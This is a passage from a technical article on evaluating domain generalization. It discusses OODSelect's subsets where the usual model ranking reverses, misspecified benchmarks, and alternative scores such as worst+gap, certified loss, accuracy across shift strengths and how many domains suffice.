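| PACS, sketches | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Smaller subsets often show stronger reversals. The correlation is −0.77 for 1,000 images from L46. For the 55,000 X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues also give −0.60 alongside a plot of the models.

Rank correlations matter more for choosing between models, because a few extreme models can dominate an ordinary correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions don't change with rank correlations. That holds for the X-rays and the comments, but for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so most models roughly keep their usual order. Overall accuracy on the PACS sketches therefore hides little of this particular problem. For L46, the correlation also weakens, from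 −0.77 to −0.22 when ranks are used, although the larger subset of 1,500 images shows a clear reversal on both measures.

The subset sizes probably overstate how many images the otherwise better models are more likely to get wrong. An image that every model classifies correctly adds to a subset's size but barely affects the correlation, so a subset can contain many such images and still show a reversal.

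A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. Suppose that for every 10 points gained on the training domains, accuracy falls by 1 point on 77% of the X-rays and rises by 20 points on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises by almost 4 points, yet the correlation between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the 77% could be close to −1, even though the loss there is small.

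### Could a search find such subsets in any data?

Salaudeen and colleagues calculated the correlations on models that the search had not used, which guards against subsets that look odd only by chance. A search with so many subsets to choose from will always find some. If models made mistakes at random, for example, the better models would happen to do worse on some images, but that pattern would not recur in new models. Random subsets of the same size had about the same positive correlation as the whole domain, except for some very small subsets.

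The new models might still have been too similar to the old ones, since one group could contain a ResNet-50 and the other a ResNet-152. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with groups that shared no architecture family. The correlations were weaker, but the conclusions were the same.

OODSelect produces a list of particular X-rays. The experiment held out no test images, so it does not show which new X-rays from the same hospital would cause the same trouble.

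Difficulty alone could also explain some of the reversals. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this because the hardest images generally have a correlation near zero. This is convincing for the X-rays and comments in the table, but much less so for VLCS, where the 800 hardest photographs already give a correlation of −0.23 and the search only lowers it to −0.33.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. If someone labelled a coyote as a dog, a good model will answer "coyote" and be marked wrong, while a poor model may answer "dog" by luck. New models would show the same pattern. The X-ray sources also differ in their annotation guidelines, so a model that learned the training hospitals' conventions very well could lose accuracy at the new hospital.

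Results from vision-language models are some evidence that wrong labels don't explain the reversals. These models learn from images and text and can classify images without training on the dataset's training domains. Those that were more accurate on the training domains also tended to be more accurate on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better vision-language models should also have done worse on them. The reversals therefore seem to depend on what the other models learned from the training domains. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to spurious features, because the models' pretraining data may have included these public datasets.

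Even a genuine reversal does not prove that a spurious feature caused it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in the X-ray records and found that a category of conditions affecting the pleura, the lining around the lungs, was more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the whole test domain (61%). The difference is statistically significant but seems too small to explain the reversal by itself.

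Salaudeen and colleagues also used AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the training data. The descriptions for TerraIncognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible problems for a camera trap, but those for the everyday photographs in VLCS included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions were unreliable.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of test example. The published conference abstract has "can be" instead, which fits the mixed results better.

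### Are the affected images further away?

Measuring distance between whole domains assigns every image in a test domain the same distance from the training data, but the affected images might still be the ones furthest from it. To test this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the most distant test images using the representation of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The correlations for these images were often positive, sometimes higher than for random images, and selecting by distance consistently did not reveal the reversals found with OODSelect.

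In sets of ten PACS sketches, the correlation was 0.52 for the most distant images, 0.37 for random ones and −0.48 for those chosen by OODSelect. Ten images are very few, and distances were measured in CLIP's representation and may differ in the tested models' own. Still, the results suggest that selecting the most distant images is a poor way to find those on which the usual ranking reverses.

Distance may still matter, though. In Salaudeen and colleagues' examples from L46, the selected images show bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, much like the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues do not report the selected images' average distance from the training data, so we can't conclude that a reversal occurs between groups of images at equal distances.

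The results suggest that models could rank differently on two equally distant domains if the domains contain different proportions of the affected images. In the made-up camera example, the ranking changes when the share of infrared images passes 60%.

The experiment also doesn't compare DG methods. The models differ in architecture, pretraining and settings, so a reversal among them doesn't show that IRM or DANN would beat ERM on the selected images. Miller and colleagues note that in earlier work DRO and several other techniques did no better than ERM on three shifted datasets, including the satellite images. Nobody has shown whether this is also true on subsets like those from OODSelect.

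The reversals are a problem for researchers who choose among trained models by their accuracy on the training domains. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found negative correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in several real datasets, and they point out that this selection rule then misses the best models. On the OODSelect subsets, the rule would tend to favour worse models even where it works well for the test domain as a whole.

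### When a benchmark can reveal a spurious feature

If most whole test domains show accuracy on the line, they may be the wrong tests for methods meant to avoid spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on such features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the link between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse in the test domain or become weak enough relative to the noise.

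The Coloured MNIST test domain meets this condition because it mostly reverses the relationship between colour and label. A domain where colour agreed with the label 80% of the time would not, because a model that relies on colour would still score higher there than one that ignores it.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube to detect a collapsed lung can miss untreated patients. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the test hospital's X-rays also have tubes, relying on the tube raises the model's accuracy on the test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified.

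One study examined widely used datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. It found that most showed accuracy on the line and identified only a few that were well specified. To build more, it recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break associations that used to hold. Its analysis of CivilComments found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well.

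The result for CivilComments may depend on which comments serve as the test domain. In the OODSelect experiment, the correlation on the whole CivilComments test domain was 0.98, the second highest of the seven test domains. All seven correlations are 0.80 or higher, so each test domain, taken whole, looks misspecified by the standard of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose, however. As with the coloured digits, ERM's high average accuracy is a good reason to use it wherever the benchmark's associations still hold. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a correlation can help on average and still harm particular groups of patients.

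Accuracy on the line is also better for ruling benchmarks out than for approving them, because the line disappears when the conditions hold but can also disappear for other reasons. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, a straight line accounted for only 44% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 93% for noise that had the same covariance as the images. Neither kind of noise reversed a link between a spurious feature and a label, so a benchmark may lack a clear line only because it contains an unusual kind of noise.

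## Alternatives to the average score

As the coloured digits showed, a leave-one-domain-out average can favour a method that fails badly in domains outside the benchmark. Some researchers have proposed scores that give more weight to bad cases, and others have asked how many domains are needed for a reliable result.

### Worst+gap

Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, keep the usual procedure of holding out each domain in turn but combine the results differently. If $E_i$ is the error on domain $i$ of a model trained on the other $N-1$ domains, their worst+gap score is

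$$\max_i E_i+\frac{1}{N-2}\Big(\max_i E_i-\min_i E_i\Big)$$

The score estimates the worst error over all possible domains, including those missing from the benchmark, so lower is better. If errors vary widely among the available domains, a worse domain probably exists, so a wider gap between their errors raises the score.

In the three domains of coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 80%, 85% and 90% of the time. The colour rule therefore has errors of 20%, 15% and 10%. Its worst+gap score is the worst error plus the difference between the worst and best errors, or 20 + 10 = 30. The shape rule has an error of 25% in every domain, so its score is 25. The colour rule has the better average, but the shape rule has the better worst+gap score. The shape rule also has the lower true worst-case error, since the colour rule's is 100%, far above its score of 30. If colour agreed with the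 label 85%, 87.5% and 90% of the time, the colour rule would score 15 + 5 = 20, which is better than the shape rule's 25. The score can reveal a spurious feature only if the feature's reliability varies enough within the benchmark.

Hwang and colleagues support the score with two theorems about a fixed model whose error ranges from $a$ to $b$ over all domains. One theorem assumes that the model's errors in the $N$ benchmark domains are independent draws from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. The largest of these errors then averages $(a+Nb)/(N+1)$. With four domains and a range of 0 to 50%, the average is 40%, and multiplying it by $(N+1)/N$ gives the true maximum of 50%. This justifies raising the largest observed error, but the range $b-a$ appears only in the theorem's margin of error.

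The other theorem assumes that the largest observed error is within $(b-a)/N$ of $b$, and the smallest within $(b-a)/N$ of $a$. The observed gap is then at least $(N-2)/N$ of the full range, so

$$b\;\le\;\max_i E_i+\frac{b-a}{N}\;\le\;\max_i E_i+\frac{1}{N-2}\Big(\max_i E_i-\min_i E_i\Big)$$

This is a strong assumption for only four domains. If the errors are uniform random draws, four of them come close enough to both ends of the range only 43% of the time, and the final bound holds about 70% of the time. The score also combines errors from $N$ different models, whereas the theorems cover only one model. To apply the theorems to the score, Hwang and colleagues assume that adding a training domain never raises a method's worst-case error.

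They tested the score on five modified datasets with many more domains than usual. Three have an artificial spurious feature: the colour of digits, a tint on pictures of cats and dogs, and a coloured line on CIFAR-10 images. Each of these has 101 domains, in which the feature agrees with the label from 0% to 100% of the time. The other two apply 15 kinds of corruption to each domain of PACS and VLCS, giving 64 domains each. They trained 14 DomainBed methods on a few domains from each dataset and measured each method's worst error across all the dataset's domains. The table shows the rank correlation of each score with that true worst error, averaged over the settings they tried.

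| Dataset | Worst+gap | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Tinted cats and dogs | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Corrupted PACS | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Corrupted VLCS | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Worst+gap does much better than the average on the datasets with an artificial spurious feature, but only slightly better on PACS and VLCS. When the available PACS domains left out one of the four styles, the correlations fell to 0.48 for worst+gap and 0.37 for the average.

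On coloured digits, selecting by the worst+gap score gave the truly best method in 25 of 36 trials, compared with 9 when selecting by the average score. Selecting by the average could raise the worst-case error by around 70 points. The best method was GroupDRO or VREx in every trial. Their objectives penalise a high worst loss and uneven losses, much as worst+gap does, so these datasets suit both the score and the methods it favours.

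Over the three datasets with a spurious feature, adding the gap term to the worst error raised the average correlation only a little, from 0.59 to 0.66 for worst+gap. The gap alone averaged 0.61. On coloured digits, the worst error alone did slightly better than the combination.

The next table applies the score to DomainBed's 2021 results for PACS. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Worst error | Best error | Worst+gap | Average error |
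|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.7 | 2.8 | 29.7 | 14.5 |
| GroupDRO | 21.7 | 3.3 | 30.9 | 15.6 |
| IRM | 23.9 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 16.5 |
| DANN | 26.5 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 16.3 |

ERM still ranks first on the worst+gap score, but IRM now ranks above DANN. DANN has a slightly lower average error than IRM, but its worst+gap score is clearly worse because of its poor accuracy on sketches.

This new ranking is not very reliable. With four domains, the score equals 1.5 times the worst error minus half the best error, so it magnifies the noise in a single domain. The pooled standard error on sketches was about 2.1 points in the 2020 results. If the 2021 results were similarly noisy, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 4.2-point difference between IRM and DANN is less than one combined standard error. The 0.2-point difference between their averages is no more reliable.

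The formula also penalises progress on the easiest domain. If DANN's error on photographs fell from 2.7% to 0.7% and nothing else changed, its score would get worse by one point.

### Certified loss

Mehra and colleagues, whose experiment showed how much accuracy can vary at equal distances, propose a score that needs no test domain. For a trained model, they estimate the highest loss that any domain within a given distance of the training data could cause:

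$$\sup_{P\,:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(z),y)\big]$$

$Q$ is the distribution of the training data's features and labels, $h$ is the model's final layer and $\rho$ is the radius of the Wasserstein ball. This is the primal problem. Nobody can search through every distribution $P$ in the ball, but the same maximum is the solution of a dual problem with one unknown number, $\gamma$:

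$$\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{(z_0,y_0)\sim Q}\big[\phi_\gamma(z_0,y_0)\big]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0,y_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(h(z),y_0)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2\big\}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how heavily we penalise moving an example. For a fixed $\gamma$, each example moves independently to the point where its loss minus the penalty is highest.

Suppose again that all the training dogs are at 0 on a line and the model labels everything at 3 or above a horse. We count an error as a loss of 1 and set $\rho$ to 1.5. Moving a dog to 3 raises the loss by 1 but incurs a penalty of $9\gamma$, so $\phi_\gamma$ is the larger of $1-9\gamma$ and zero. The dual objective is $2.25\gamma+\max(0,\,1-9\gamma)$. Its minimum is 0.25, at $\gamma=1/9$, so the model can misclassify at most a quarter of the dogs, as in the earlier calculation.

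For a real network, Mehra and colleagues' algorithm, Cert-DG, approximates the solution in four steps:

1. Compute the features of the training examples and choose a starting value for $\gamma$.
2. Move each feature vector a small step in the direction that most increases its loss minus $\gamma$ times its squared distance from the original.
3. Raise $\gamma$ if the average squared distance moved is above $\rho^2$, and lower it if the average is below.
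4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 over the training data, then put the final values into the dual formula. The result is the certified loss.

With 1,000 examples, this takes about a minute for one radius. The result is an estimate because the small steps may stop short of the true maximum, which would make the certified loss too low.

The table compares actual and certified loss for WM and G2DM on each domain. Each certified loss is for a ball just large enough to reach that domain.

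| Unseen domain | WM: actual | WM: certified | G2DM: actual | G2DM: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.82 | 2.63 | 1.16 | 11.57 |
| Photographs | 0.35 | 2.14 | 0.45 | 11.23 |
| Digits at 30° | 0.26 | 1.87 | 0.24 | 4.54 |
| Digits at 45° | 1.21 | 3.76 | 1.25 | 7.21 |

WM has the lower certified loss in all four cases, although G2DM is more accurate on every domain except photographs. Mehra and colleagues found that WM also had a lower certified loss than CDAN and VREx. They point out that WM minimises a Wasserstein distance during training, which closely matches how they calculate the certified loss. The score therefore favours their own method, and they leave open which method is best overall.

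The certified losses are also very pessimistic. A model that gives each of the seven PACS classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 7$, or 1.95, in every possible domain. This useless model would have a lower certified loss than both WM and G2DM on paintings and photographs, so certified loss is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

Part of G2DM's high certified loss may come from overconfidence. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, and a loss of 11.57 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about one in 100,000. Doubling the weights of a model's final layer would leave its predicted classes unchanged but increase the loss on its confident mistakes. Using certified accuracy instead would avoid this problem, but it is zero for every model from a normalised distance of 1 onwards, so it would not help at a distance such as 1.2, where G2DM's accuracy varied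 widely.

The worst-case loss may also be too pessimistic because the worst distribution could contain feature vectors that no image could produce. Mehra and colleagues checked this on digits by searching over altered images instead of features, and got very similar losses.

The guarantee covers only domains with the same class proportions as the training data, so it would not apply to a hospital with a higher proportion of sick patients. Measuring a new domain's distance from the training data also requires labels from that domain, so a user without them cannot tell which certified loss applies.

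### Training for a lower certified loss

Mehra and colleagues use the same calculation in DR-DG, a training procedure that can be added to any DG method. At the start of each pass through the data, they measure the distance to the nearest misclassified points and set $\rho$ to $F$ times that distance. For each batch of images, they approximate the worst features within radius $\rho$, then update the network to lower the sum of its loss on those features and the DG method's own loss. On PACS, this adds about three seconds per pass.

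The table shows the results for WM. For digits, the three values of $F$ were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and for PACS they were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Training | Digits at 45°: accuracy | Actual loss | Certified loss | Paintings: accuracy | Actual loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM alone | 65.59% | 1.21 | 3.76 | 73.24% | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| Lowest $F$ | 61.12% | 1.24 | 2.02 | 71.48% | 0.92 | 2.21 |
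| Middle $F$ | 54.26% | 1.36 | 1.78 | 69.58% | 1.01 | 2.12 |
| Highest $F$ | 54.46% | 1.41 | 1.77 | 74.23% | 0.88 | 1.53 |

On digits at 45°, the middle setting more than halves the certified loss but lowers accuracy by 11 points. Mehra and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy on the training domains as minor, but the drop on this unseen domain is clearly larger than that. The lowest setting is a better compromise there, because it achieves most of the reduction in certified loss and lowers accuracy by 4.5 points.

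On paintings, the highest setting has the lowest certified loss and the highest accuracy. But accuracy falls and then rises as $F$ increases, so random variation between training runs may explain the one-point gain over WM alone. On photographs, the same setting lowers accuracy by about 2 points.

DR-DG makes actual losses a better guide to the worst case. On digits at 45°, the gap between actual and certified loss shrinks from 2.55 to about 0.4 at the middle setting. Almost all of this comes from a lower certified loss, and the rest from a higher actual loss. The effect is much weaker for G2DM on paintings. Its certified loss falls from 11.57 to 8.26 at the highest setting, which is still far above WM's without DR-DG.

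### Accuracy over degrees of shift

Worst+gap and certified loss each reduce a model's behaviour to a single number. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) instead recommends measuring accuracy at many strengths of the same change. Here is a made-up case of two models, tested on increasingly noisy digits, in which a single test would mislead.

| Model | No noise | Mild noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
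|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 97% | 80% | 35% |
| B | 96% | 90% | 80% | 68% |

Methods A and B are equally accurate in a test at moderate noise. Their full accuracy curves show that A is better at lower noise and B at higher noise, and that A's accuracy collapses just above the tested level.

The 2023 experiments showed similar patterns in trained networks. One dataset, NoisyMNIST, adds random noise to handwritten digits at ten strengths. All the test sets use the same 10,000 digits, so differences between strengths do not come from the choice of images. The researchers trained models with ERM and more than 20 DG methods, varying the settings and random starting weights. The models that did best under mild noise were often much worse than others under strong noise. At one point, a slight increase in noise reduced the accuracy of the previously best models by more than 10% on average.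 Larger networks lessened the problem but did not remove it.

ERM did worst at the strongest noise level and a method called CAD did best, though both were highly accurate on clean digits. Maps of which pixels mattered most to each model suggested that ERM did worst because it relied on small local details, which predict the label well until noise destroys them.

A model that copes with a strong change does not always cope with a milder one. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits were also accurate at the noise levels in between, but training on upright and strongly rotated digits could reduce accuracy on slightly rotated ones. With CIFAR-10 photographs altered to look as if taken in poor light, the outcome depended on how dark the training images were. Training on the darkest ones lowered accuracy even on unaltered photographs.

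Pretraining did not reliably flatten the curves. The researchers trained only a new final layer on top of CLIP, the network pretrained on pictures and captions. CLIP was as accurate as networks trained from scratch on clean digits, but far less accurate than they were once noise was added. On rotated digits, it was slightly less accurate than they were under small rotations and much more accurate under large ones. The researchers suspect that CLIP's pretraining data contained many rotated images but very few with this kind of noise.

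A curve of accuracy against distance covers only one kind of change to the data. Comparing accuracy at equal distances requires curves for several kinds of change, as in Mehra and colleagues' plots. Researchers can draw these curves only for changes they can apply in steps, such as noise, rotation, lighting or resolution. PACS has no such steps between a photograph and a sketch.

### How many domains are enough?

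A PACS result is based on four domains, whichever score is used. If we treat them as a random sample of drawing and picture styles, we can calculate how precisely they measure a method's average accuracy over all styles. ERM's four accuracies in the 2021 results have a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so their average has a standard error of 4.1 points. With four observations, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.2 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 73% to 98%.

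Comparing two methods on the same domains is more precise, but still not precise enough to show which is better. ERM beats DANN by 1.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from about −3.5 to +7.2, so DANN could be better over all styles. The interval is rough because the four runs share most of their training data and four accuracies are too few to check for a normal distribution. Repeating each run with new random seeds would not narrow the interval much, because most of the variation is between domains.

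Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a method fails in one domain out of ten, there is a 66% chance that it will fail in none of four randomly chosen domains. It takes 29 domains to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study theoretically how many training domains a method needs to find a classifier whose error is at most a threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, in almost every domain. They assume that domains are drawn at random from a larger population, and that some classifier in the available class meets the threshold in every domain with a margin $\alpha$ to spare. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

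Their answer depends on the *domain shattering dimension*. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in the first group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. For example, photographs and sketches are shattered if the class has a classifier that works on both, one that works only on photographs, one only on sketches and one on neither. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set.

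Dwork and colleagues analyse a procedure that minimises the worst error among $n$ training domains, as GroupDRO does with losses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of all domains where its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

No method can do much better in general, though the proof requires adding a few domains to the population and using a slightly stricter error threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method needs about 50 training domains when the dimension is 5 and the tolerance for bad domains is 10%.

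The number can be much smaller if the domains are alike. If every classifier has nearly the same error in all of them, the domain shattering dimension is at most 1. In general, it is at most proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$ times the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For large neural networks, that limit is probably too high to be useful. Dwork and colleagues say the domain shattering dimension is hard to compute, so the theory does not give the number of drawing styles PACS should have.

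Adding training domains does not help if they carry no information about the test domain. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider a diagnostic tool developed at large research hospitals for use in rural areas. If all the research hospitals have identical patients, data from any number of them may reveal nothing about a very different rural population. Without assumptions linking the domains, no method can guarantee a low error there. The researchers therefore keep every classifier whose error is below a threshold at all the observed hospitals, and aim only for a model that does about as well in the new population as the worst of these classifiers.

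Even this goal can require a number of labelled examples proportional to the number of hospitals. If classifiers may fail at 1% of the hospitals, the number of examples is multiplied by only about 100, ignoring logarithms, however many hospitals there are. With 1,000 hospitals, the researchers then need roughly a tenth as many examples. Allowing these failures doesn't remove the need for more hospitals as the domain shattering dimension grows, when the hospitals are a random sample.

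The number of examples needed from each domain may also depend on how many domains there are. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives such a relationship but does not test it in experiments.

### When the average is the right score

The average is a sensible score for a user who cares about the total number of errors and whose future domains resemble the benchmark's mix. If a company sorts equal numbers of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method with the highest average accuracy makes the fewest mistakes, even if most of them are on sketches. A company with a different mix can weight each domain's accuracy by its share of the images. Based on the 2021 results, DANN would make fewer mistakes than ERM on a mix of paintings and sketches if more than 77% of the images were paintings, although DANN's lead on paintings did not appear in the 2020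 results.

The average is also less noisy than a score that depends mainly on the worst domain. Between DomainBed's two versions, ERM's lead over DANN on PACS grew from 1.1 to 1.8 points in average accuracy, but from 4.0 to 8.8 points in worst+gap.

Whether high error in some domains is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Dwork and colleagues give the example of one classifier with a 30% error in every domain and another with no errors in half of the domains and a 50% error in the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, and is the better choice if every error does equal harm. If the domains are hospitals and a tool that is wrong half the time is unusable, the first is better.

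Hwang and colleagues judge both scores by how well they track the worst error over all domains, which favours a score based on the worst domain. Their results do not show that the average score is a poor predictor of average accuracy in new domains.

The average can still mislead a user who cares only about average accuracy, if the benchmark's domains are unrepresentative. Suppose that future domains of coloured digits are equally likely to have any level of colour agreement from 0% to 100%. The colour rule will be right 50% of the time on average and the shape rule 75%. The shape rule would also have the higher average on a benchmark with domains spread over that whole range, whereas the colour rule has the higher average on the one with only 80%, 85% and 90% agreement.
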